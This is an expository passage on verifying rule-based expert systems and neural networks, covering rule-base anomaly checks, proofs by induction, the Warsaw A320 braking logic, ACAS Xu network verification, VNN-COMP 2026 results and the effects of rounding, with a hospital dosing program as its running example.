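| Redundancy | Two rules with the same conditions, where one rule's conclusions include the other's | "Weak kidneys: halve the dose" and "Weak kidneys: halve the dose and tell the ward" |
| Conflict | Two rules with the same conditions and contradictory conclusions | "Under 12: allow the drug" and "Under 12: forbid the drug" |
| Subsumption | Two rules with the same conclusion, where one has an extra condition | "Under 12: forbid the drug" and "Under 12 with asthma: forbid the drug" |
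| Circularity | A chain of rules that leads back to its starting point | "High risk: monitor the patient" and "Monitored patient: treat as high risk" |
| Missing rule | A combination of conditions that no rule covers | Rules for normal and weak kidneys, but none for failed kidneys |

These checks depend only on the form of the rules, so a computer can run them without any medical knowledge. They would not flag the hospital's two rules for kidney patients, one of which halves a dose and the other raises it again, because the rules have different conditions and their conclusions do not formally contradict each other.

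CHECK and similar tools looked for inconsistency in pairs of rules. Rushby gave a set of five rules that such a tool would pass:

- If P or Q, then A.
- If Q or R, then B.
- If A and B, then T.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

No pair of these rules has any of the problems that CHECK could detect. But if Q is true, the program concludes both A and B, and from these it concludes both D and not-D.

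Two other researchers, Bellman and Walter, had a method that catches this by tracing each conclusion back to the inputs that lead to it. The program concludes D when P ∨ Q is true and not-D when Q ∨ R is true (∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and"). The rules are therefore consistent only if (P ∨ Q) ∧ (Q ∨ R) can never be true. This formula simplifies to Q ∨ (P ∧ R), so Q alone produces a contradiction, and so do P and R together. Five of the eight possible combinations of P, Q and R lead to a contradiction.

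The same method finds gaps. In one of Bellman and Walter's examples, the rules set a variable to "high", "medium" or "false", depending on a yes-or-no condition and a whole number v. When the condition doesn't hold, the rules give "high" if v is above 20, "medium" if v is above 6 but no more than 20, and "false" if v is below 6. No rule covers v = 6. Bellman and Walter needed several pages of algebra to show this. Rushby gave the conditions to a theorem prover, which could not prove that they covered every case. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", it found a proof in a couple of seconds.

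Rushby's more basic complaint was that the people building these tools had not defined consistency. As statements of logic, his five rules are consistent, because they are all true if P, Q and R are false. A logician would infer that Q is false. A rule interpreter does not make that inference, and if someone enters Q as a fact, it asserts both D and not-D. An engineer who used the logician's definition would therefore approve a rule base that can contradict itself. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* later defined the anomalies formally, because the earlier ad hoc definitions had made it hard to tell exactly what some tools did.

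Even when anomalies are defined exactly, finding one only suggests a possible error. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, explain that a flagged rule may be intentional and that a real error may not match any known anomaly. For example, some developers write conflicting rules on purpose so that the program will offer several conclusions. A clean report from a checker therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, though it may well reduce how much a domain expert, such as a pharmacist, has to read.

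### A proof with three rules

Rushby showed what a proof involves with three rules from a textbook program that packs groceries:

- Put a large item in a bag that is empty or holds large items, if the bag is not full.
- Put a medium item in a bag that is empty or holds medium items, if the bag is not full.
- Put a small item in any bag that is not full.

A bag is full when it holds six large items, twelve medium ones, twenty-four small ones, or an equivalent mixture. The heaviest large item weighs 4 lb, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 lb each. Bags may break at 30 lb, so the specification is that every bag always weighs less than that.

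Testing every order is impossible. The store in the example sells six products, so there are 6ʳ possible orders of r items. With a limit of 100 items per customer, there are about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ possible orders in total.

A proof by induction avoids listing them. The engineer shows that the property holds at the start, and then that no rule can lead from a state where it holds to one where it doesn't. If both are true, the property holds in every state that the program can reach. The bags start empty, so the property holds at the start. That leaves one step for each rule:

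- **Large items.** A bag that is not full holds at most five large items, which weigh up to 20 lb. One more brings the total to 24 lb at most.
- **Medium items.** A bag that is not full holds at most eleven medium items, which weigh up to 22 lb. One more again brings the total to 24 lb at most.
- **Small items.** A bag with fourteen small items may weigh 28 lb and is not full. One more can bring it to 30 lb, so the proof fails.

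A failed proof step doesn't always reveal a fault, because the program may never reach the state where the step fails. Here the program can reach it. A customer who buys fifteen small 2 lb jars may get a bag that breaks, and the rules allow up to twenty-four jars in one bag, a total of 48 lb.

Rushby's suggested repairs were stronger bags or an extra condition on the rule for small items. The obvious condition, no more than fourteen small items in a bag, isn't enough, because a bag with four large items weighs up to 16 lb and has room for eight small ones, which can add another 16 lb. It is enough to let the program add a small item only if 4L + 2M + 2S will be at most 28 afterwards, where L, M and S are the numbers of large, medium and small items in the bag. An engineer who redoes the proof after each repair will discover which repairs are inadequate.

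This kind of proof also avoids checking the 44,850 pairs of rules in the hospital's program, since it needs only one step for each of the three hundred rules. The difficult part is often finding a property strong enough for every step to work. In a real system, engineers may need to add several facts about the program's internal state before they can prove the property they care about.

### When the interpreter gets logic wrong

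The grocery proof assumes that the interpreter applies the rules correctly. Rushby warned that developers often gave up logical correctness to make interpreters faster. One of his examples was Prolog, a logic-based programming language that answers a question by matching it against stored facts and rules. Suppose a program contains the fact that every number is less than its successor, and a user asks whether any number is less than itself. The question matches the fact only if some number is its own successor.

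No such number exists, and a correct interpreter would reject the match because it is circular. But testing for circular matches takes time, and the Prolog interpreters of that period left the test out. Such an interpreter was unsound because it could answer "yes", drawing a false conclusion from a true premise. A person who read only the stored fact would find no error.

Rule order caused further trouble, as it did with the two kidney rules. Rushby noted that small variations in the input, or irrelevant material in the knowledge base, could change which rule the interpreter chose, so two nearly identical cases could get very different answers. He recommended a test mode, which no expert-system software had at the time, where the interpreter would explore every successful sequence of rules instead of stopping at the first.

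He also recommended making small changes to the test cases and to any numbers in the rules, to see whether the output changed sharply. The developers of MYCIN, the program that advised on infections, had done this with its certainty factors and found that the exact values made little difference. This was reassuring, because it was rather unclear what the factors meant.

But some proofs do not depend on the order in which rules run. The steps of the grocery proof cover every rule that could run next, so the conclusion holds whichever one the interpreter chooses. The hospital can prove its dose ceiling in the same way. The rule that halves a dose can't push it over the ceiling, and neither can the rule that raises a dose to the drug's minimum effective level, provided that this level is no higher than the ceiling. The engineers would have to check that condition for the lightest patients.

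Proving a property like this requires knowing only which steps the interpreter may take and that it carries out each one correctly, so the execution need not be exactly defined. Proving that every kidney patient gets a halved dose also requires information about the order of the steps, because the statement is false for some orders.

### Rules generated from a model

Rushby doubted that better checkers would make hand-written rule bases trustworthy. Crude checkers kept finding problems, and he asked how many deeper ones they missed. As evidence, he cited Pearce's comparison of two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. One had 110 hand-written rules. A checking program found seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. The other had 75 rules that a computer had generated from a model of the power supply. The checker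 found no problems in these rules, and the system correctly diagnosed all 14 faults and took half as long to develop.

*The Induction of Fault Diagnosis Systems from Qualitative Models* (Pearce, 1988) describes a method for deriving diagnostic rules from a qualitative model, which describes a device in terms such as "high" and "low" instead of exact numbers. The computer simulates the failure of each component in turn and records the symptoms. A learning algorithm then produces a set of diagnostic rules from these cases. The rules correctly diagnose every component failure in the model, so their accuracy on the real device depends on how well the model matches it.

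The test was small, with only fourteen faults, all of them simulated. The learned system might be expected to do well on these because it had learned from simulated failures, and its score doesn't show how it would do on a satellite in orbit. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the view that rules are safe and learning is risky. Both systems consisted of explicit rules, and the more reliable rules were those an algorithm had learned from examples. The advantage of the learned rules was that engineers had a model to compare them with.

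Rushby compared rules to assembly language, which suits machines better than human readers. He thought engineers should examine the underlying model, as programmers examine source code and leave the translation to a compiler. For critical applications, he recommended abandoning rule-based expert systems that had no causal model behind them. This would exclude many of the systems that people now remember as the verifiable kind of AI. It would probably also exclude the hospital's three hundred rules, unless the pharmacists could derive them from an account of how the body processes each drug.

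### How much anyone verified in practice

Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, argued that rule-based systems might be easier to verify and validate than conventional code if developers documented their requirements properly. O'Keefe and O'Leary agreed that a small rule-based program may be easier to verify than a large Fortran program, but thought that large expert systems had the same problems as any other large software.

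The condition about documentation mattered a great deal. French, Culbert and Hamilton describe a survey of expert-system projects at NASA, other government agencies and companies in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*. Fewer than half of the projects had any documented requirements. The deployed systems were generally less accurate or reliable than their users and developers had expected, though the survey could not show whether the systems were poor or the expectations unrealistic. Many of the developers were experts in the subject matter with little programming experience.

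French and colleagues then worked with two groups at NASA. One had built a program that monitored the Space Shuttle for electrical faults. Part of its testing consisted of about ten special cases, and the developers considered that part finished once the program passed them all. The other group was assessing prototypes for a planned space station. French and colleagues intended to check these against minimum competency requirements, but the station's design changed, and no prototype reached that stage.

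There were exceptions. In the 1990s, researchers used model checking, which searches a system's possible states for violations of a specification, on part of the AI software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. But engineers usually did not obtain the guarantees that people associate with rule-based AI, though they could have. Even the formal evaluation of MYCIN used only ten cases. The hospital has a proof of the dose ceiling, so it could lose a kind of guarantee that most owners of expert systems never had.

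### The Warsaw landing

Explicit logic can also work exactly as written and still contribute to an accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a tailwind. Apart from its wheel brakes, it had two main ways to slow down: spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either can be disastrous if it deploys at the wrong moment in flight, so the control logic allowed them only when the sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed.

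Let C_L and C_R mean that the shock absorbers on the left and right main landing gear are compressed, and let W_L and W_R mean that the wheels on each side are turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. The logic allowed the spoilers to extend after landing when

(C_L ∧ C_R) ∨ (W_L ∧ W_R)

was true. The reversers required C_L ∧ C_R. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that also depended on wheel speed.

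The pilots banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 m along the runway. The left wheels did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m, so C_L was false until then. The tyres were probably aquaplaning, or sliding on a layer of water, so the wheels did not spin up normally. Both halves of the formula were therefore false while the aircraft travelled along the runway, and the crew could not override the logic. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

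Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the landing to estimate how much each factor contributed. The aircraft landed much faster than normal. When its nose wheel touched down at 149 knots, the wings still supported an estimated 49.5 tonnes. That left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the roughly 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both shock absorbers (about 6.3 each). By Leyman's estimate, even a landing with level wings would have delayed the braking by about four seconds.

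Airbus's A330 and A340 treated one main landing gear plus the nose wheel as evidence of landing. Leyman calculated that if only that logic had been changed, the aircraft would have stopped at 2,745 m on a 2,830 m runway, or at 2,510 m if it had also not aquaplaned. But it would also have stopped in time, at 2,225 m, if the pilots had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual. Leyman concluded that the crew's decisions, the aircraft's design and the conditions at the airport were all causes, and that singling one out was not useful.

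The braking logic was short, explicit and written by people, so engineers could have proved that the spoilers would never extend on landing unless the formula was true. The proof would have been correct, but it would have ruled out only deployment in the air, and the danger at Warsaw was that the spoilers stayed retracted on the ground. When doing nothing is also dangerous, a minimum competency requirement needs to cover both kinds of failure. The hospital has the same problem, because a program that always proposes 0 mg satisfies the dose ceiling.

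Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* shows how formal methods can help find ambiguities in a system's description. Ladkin translated the braking description in the pilots' manual into diagrams with an exact logical meaning. This exposed several ambiguities, including conditions that combined "and" and "or" without brackets. For example, "A or B, when C" may mean (A ∨ B) ∧ C or A ∨ (B ∧ C), which give different answers when A is true and C is false.

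Ladkin also recommended using separate variables for a fact about the world and for what the sensors report about it. With one variable called "touchdown", a reader can easily forget that the two may differ. With "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown", anyone proving something about the aircraft has to state when they are equal, and a pilot or test engineer can then challenge that assumption. In the dosing program, the two variables would be the patient's weight and the weight in the record.

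Writing the assumption down doesn't make it true, however. Harper argues in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* that developers learn from formal methods "how to define a system, not what system to define". They take the initial statement of required behaviour as an axiom and can't prove within the method that it is the right one. O'Keefe and O'Leary made a similar point about expert systems, which are both software and models of someone's knowledge, so the model may be wrong even if the software is free of errors.

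### Faults that remain after verification

Proofs about software also rest on assumptions about other software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems, which run on several computers that exchange messages. The systems' developers had proved important properties of them, but the researchers found sixteen bugs by reviewing and testing the code. Some could crash servers or produce wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions. The researchers then built a tool for testing these boundaries that could detect thirteen of the sixteen bugs.

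The program that checks the proof may be faulty too. In *Testing Dafny*, Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) studied a programming language that comes with its own verifier. They generated random programs whose correct verification result they already knew, and compared that result with the verifier's output. They found bugs in the verifier and in the compilers that turn verified programs into runnable code. Verification is still useful, since the sixteen bugs in the distributed systems were mostly outside the parts that the developers had verified. But engineers should also test a verified system, especially where it meets other software.

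In the hospital, the proof of the dose ceiling covers the rules but not the code that reads a patient's weight from the record, the screen that displays the dose, or the verifier the engineers used. Most of that software, including its faults, would stay in place if a network replaced the rules.

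## Proving properties of a trained network

If the hospital replaces its rules with a neural network, the engineers need a new proof that the dose never exceeds the ceiling. They give a verifier the trained network, a region of possible inputs, and a property the output should have. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) writes the region and the property as conditions, φ_pre and φ_post. For the hospital, φ_pre could say that the patient weighs between 0.5 and 300 kg, and φ_post that the dose is at most the ceiling.

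Many verifiers search for an input that breaks the property. If the verifier finds one, it reports a counterexample, which the engineers can confirm by running the network once. If it rules out every input in the region, it has proved the property. If it runs out of time first, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Many networks consist of units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Such a unit, called a rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. This network has two inputs and two units:

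y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the engineers want to prove that y is never more than 1.5.

The quickest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for the second unit, so y lies between 0 and 2. These *interval bounds* are correct, but they don't prove that y is at most 1.5, because they treat the two units as independent. Both units could output 1 only if x₁ exceeded x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1. (The toy dosing network didn't have this problem because each input appeared in it only once.)

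The verifier can do better by splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first unit outputs x₁ − x₂ and the second outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, so y is again at most 1.

This proves the property. The split only helps if the verifier keeps track of the fact that x₂ − x₁ is the negative of x₁ − x₂. Otherwise, it would still have to allow for the second unit outputting anything up to 1 in the first case, and the bound would stay at 2. If the engineers had asked for y ≤ 0.9 instead, the verifier would have found the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y = 1.

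Kwiatkowska notes that the best performers in recent competitions replace each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the verifier has a proof without any splitting.

Straight-line bounds aren't always tight enough to prove a true property. If the second unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) instead, its input also lies between −1 and 1, and the same lines give y ≤ x₁ + ½, which can be as high as 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. To prove that y is at most 1.2, the verifier would have to split the problem into cases.

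### Why the cases multiply

In this second network, the inputs to the two units can have any of the four combinations of signs. The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1 are the diagonals of the square of possible network inputs and cut it into four triangles. Within each triangle the network is a linear function, whose maximum is easy to find.

A unit is undecided if its input can have either sign within the region. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and in the worst case the verifier has to examine all of them. Thirty undecided units give about a billion combinations. At a thousandth of a second each, examining them would take about twelve days, and examining the combinations for sixty units would take more than thirty million years.

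In practice, verifiers can skip most combinations. Some are impossible, like both units being positive in the first network, and a single bound often eliminates a large group at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that delays splitting as long as possible. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. The paper reports that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

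But Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*. The problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, such as those for a counterexample. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly. A method that always quickly found one, or showed that none existed, could be adapted to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

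The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let A, B and C each be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) is 1 if the clause "A or B or C" is true and 0 if it is false. A puzzle with n such clauses becomes a network that adds n of these expressions, and its output reaches n only if every clause is true. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore quickly solve any puzzle of this kind, a problem already known to be NP-complete.

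This result concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. One task has 100 networks made from random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### Networks that replaced a table

The hospital's decision has a real precedent in ACAS Xu, a system under development to stop unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5° per second), strong left or strong right (3° per second), or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its developers modelled encounters between aircraft as a mathematical decision problem, computed the best advice for each situation in advance, and stored the results in a large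 table. The table was neat in the original sense because its entries followed from a theory, although nobody had written them by hand.

The table took up more than 2 GB, which raised concern that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory for it. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate it, which together needed less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude (nine options). Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and gives each piece of advice a score, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

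Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, which accept a continuous range of inputs, so a fault could lie between the tested ones. They used Reluplex to check ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
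| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | Proved for 4, one timeout, one counterexample |

A single network with 300 undecided units could in principle require checking about 10⁹⁰ cases, but the 41 proofs of the first property took 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours in total.

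The 35 networks that broke the second property behaved acceptably. They strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away, and the property had been too strict. The other counterexample was a real discrepancy. After advising a weak left turn, one network could give advice that differed from the table's when the vertical separation was large, and the developers planned to retrain it. The old table was useful as a standard for judging the new networks, and the hospital could use its three hundred rules in the same way, though only where it trusts them.

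These proofs take much less computing time than they did in 2017. The 2026 competition included 186 checks of the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all 186, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

### Safe advice can add up to a collision

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in response. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed this closed loop, in which the networks' advice changes their later inputs.

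They made assumptions that favoured the system. Its sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so that there were only finitely many inputs to try. Then they worked backwards:

1. They listed every state in which the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.
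2. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept the ones where the advice would have led to the dangerous state.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states were left, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search gets back to that distance, the system can guide two aircraft from a normal start into a near collision. This usually happened within a minute. When Bak and Tran ran the same starting positions through the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft also came dangerously close.

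In one case, a slow aircraft met a fast intruder. The networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but by then it was too late. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran point out that the usual way to evaluate such systems is to compare the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

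Simulation was a poor way to find these cases. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two situations. They found about 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only about seven in all 150 million runs when the altitudes were converging.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system was safe, and proved that it was safe with rounding for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision when using the original networks, without rounding. Their proof doesn't cover those networks, but the developers could add the rounding to the aircraft's software. The result would behave like a large lookup table, which is what the networks had replaced, but would presumably need far less memory. The proof also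 checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second, but two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say that their method could be extended to continuous time.

Their analysis covered only the networks, so it doesn't show how many of these collisions the table would have prevented. But correct proofs about single decisions can still fail to rule out the main danger. The hospital has the same problem. Even if no dose exceeds 100 mg, the amount in the body can climb towards 200 mg when a patient clears only half of the drug between doses.

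The 2026 competition also includes some closed-loop problems. In one set, the network included the motion of the controlled system, so the verifier could check whether any step led out of a safe set of states. This is the same kind of induction as in Rushby's proof about grocery bags. Three tools solved all twelve problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples, but these systems had only two to six state variables.

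When a property fails for some inputs, engineers may want to know where it holds. Bak and Tran narrowed the speed range by hand, while Kwiatkowska describes methods that start from the property and compute a set of inputs certain to satisfy it. In the first hand-worked network, the property y ≤ 0.5 is false in general, but it holds wherever the two inputs differ by at most 0.5, which is three quarters of the square. If the inputs described patients, the property could hold for a different share of them, because patients may not be spread evenly over the square.

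### How large a network can be

Many of the competition's other tasks involve *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, meaning every x′ whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most δ. For an image, the numbers are the brightness values of its pixels. A verifier can check this property for one image at a time, without a definition of what the image shows.

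Verification time depends heavily on the size of the region, because more units are undecided in a larger one. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.01 in six seconds but needed about four hours for δ = 0.1.

Thirteen tools entered the main part of the 2026 competition, which had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182, so it solved 94% of the problems. Its results on seven of the tasks show how little the size of a network says about the difficulty:

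| Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
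| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tools solved every problem for the largest network, although some of those problems allowed changes to only a few pixels. The percentages also depend on how each task's designers chose its problems. For several image tasks, they left out images that a simple method could already verify, so the tools would probably do better on randomly chosen images.

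One task in the competition involves rewriting a network as another that computes the same function but whose properties are harder to prove. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on how the network is written, so developers can train networks that are easier to verify.

Even then, the guarantees cover only some inputs. One network trained in this way labelled 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of all the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the label would stay correct if each brightness value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 255. It timed out on another 6.6%. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 60.3% of the images and timed out on 14.3%. If the networks were robust on every image that timed out, the narrower one would be robust on 72.6% of the images and the wider one on 74.6%. The wider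 network may therefore be more robust, but α,β-CROWN could not prove it within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The hospital's dosing network would probably be among the easier ones to verify. Like the ACAS Xu networks, it could have a handful of numerical inputs and a few hundred units, and the engineers could try to prove at once that the dose never exceeds the ceiling for any possible patient. A network that read scans of the patient would be much harder to verify.

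### Transformers and language models

Language models use transformers, which contain more complicated operations than ReLU, such as multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. Straight-line bounds fit these operations less well. The vision transformers in the competition had at most three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of the problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result is hard to assess because the task's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. They warn that the task may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

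A proof about a sentence classifier can cover less than it seems to. One of the classifiers has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The designers generated variations of a sentence, converted them to numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier checked whether the network labelled every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a user's own wording may fall outside the box.

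*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and checks complete language models, though small ones by current standards. The larger, GPT-2, has 124 million parameters and chooses the next word or word fragment from 50,257 options. The method estimates how far the output can move when the input changes slightly, and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. Some certificates were false until the researchers raised the factor to 2. They then found no false certificates in 450 checks, but the share of cases certified at the main test setting fell from 54% to 40%. Because the researchers chose the factor by experiment, the result is well-tested evidence of robustness but not a proof.

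Such a certificate would also prove very little about safety. It would guarantee that the model's next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change by a tiny amount, but not that the word is true or harmless. A change that small probably doesn't correspond to any different sentence a person could type.

### Proofs that use an explanation

A verifier that splits on signs doesn't use any knowledge of what the network computes. Someone who notices that the first hand-worked network computes the distance |x₁ − x₂| can prove y ≤ 1 in one line, since two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. A *compact proof* uses an explanation of a network's internals in this way to skip most of the cases.

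A trained network rarely matches its explanation exactly. Training might produce these weights instead:

y = ReLU(1.02x₁ − 0.99x₂) + ReLU(0.98x₂ − 1.01x₁)

This is still roughly the distance between the inputs. For a proof, the engineer has to bound how far y can be from that distance. The input to each unit differs from the ideal version by at most 0.03, and ReLU never enlarges a difference, so y is within 0.06 of the distance. Since the distance is at most 1, y is at most 1.06. The true maximum is 1.02, so the bound from this explanation is slightly loose, but it can be proved without splitting.

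This approach could partly answer Barez and colleagues' objection about interpretability, that researchers may explain one mechanism and miss another. In a compact proof, a missed mechanism widens the gap between the network and the explanation, so the engineer gets a weak bound, or none, but not a false one. However, a large network has many small differences from its explanation, and a proof that allows for the worst case of each may give a bound too loose to be useful. In the example, two units already account for an allowance of 0.06.

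### When the proof and the program differ

Most of these methods assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a network's last layer calculates a dose as 100 − ((c + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶), where c is a reduction of 1 mg for certain patients. In exact arithmetic, those patients get 99 mg, and a verifier could correctly prove that they never get more. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, c is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to 10¹⁶, so the installed program gives those patients 100 mg even though the proof is valid.

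Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, although someone could plant them. The usual rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when an output is very close to the limit. Engineers can allow for them by proving a slightly stricter property. If they can show that rounding on the hospital's hardware never changes a dose by more than 0.01 mg, they can prove a ceiling 0.01 mg lower than the one they need.

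Verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Reluplex regularly checked its accumulated error and recalculated if it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues said this did not guarantee soundness. Bak and Tran avoided part of the problem by running the networks instead of reasoning about their layers. PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition, and its developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

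Rounding also makes it hard to score competitions between verification tools. In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of breaking a property, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026, a counterexample counted against another tool's proof only if it broke the property with no tolerance when run with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues admit that a borderline case might still give a different result on another system.

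Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 of these, which its developer attributed partly to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94, and the winner had one. SobolBox reported that properties held after searching a sample of inputs, a method its developer described as unsound. Vibecheck, which Bak and a colleague had built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and had no wrong answers.

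The organisers eventually want each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until that is possible, the hospital could run two verifiers that work in different ways and test the installed network near the dose ceiling.

### When there is nothing to prove

A faster computer or a better verifier would help with the timeouts, but not with a property that nobody can state. Without a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, a verifier can't prove that a car's camera system recognises pedestrians, whether the detector is learned or written by hand.

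Local robustness is a substitute that people can state. It means that the network's answer stays the same near a given image, not that the answer is right. If the network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, a robustness proof guarantees that it will keep doing so under small changes to the image. A network that labels every image as empty road is perfectly robust. The certified accuracy figures for photographs partly correct for this, because they count only images that a person has labelled, but they apply only to those images and their close neighbours. Kwiatkowska would prefer properties based on meaningful changes to a scene rather than changes to individual pixels.

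Some tasks in the competition move in that direction. In one, the property allows for small camera movements, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, one network generates pictures of vehicles at a chosen distance and a second network estimates the distance from each picture. The verifier can then check that the estimate is always close to the chosen distance. This property is precise and matters on the road, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a vehicle in fog, or produces one at the wrong distance, the proof doesn't show that the second network will estimate the distance correctly from a real picture of one.

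## Estimating failure rates by testing

The hospital can estimate how often its network fails by having a pharmacist judge whether each of many proposed doses is acceptable. It can't prove that the network doses as well as an experienced pharmacist, because nobody can write that requirement down precisely. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this kind of testing as treating software as a black box, in which testers supply inputs and check the outputs "without examination of internal structure". The method is the same whether the software consists of three hundred rules or a neural network.

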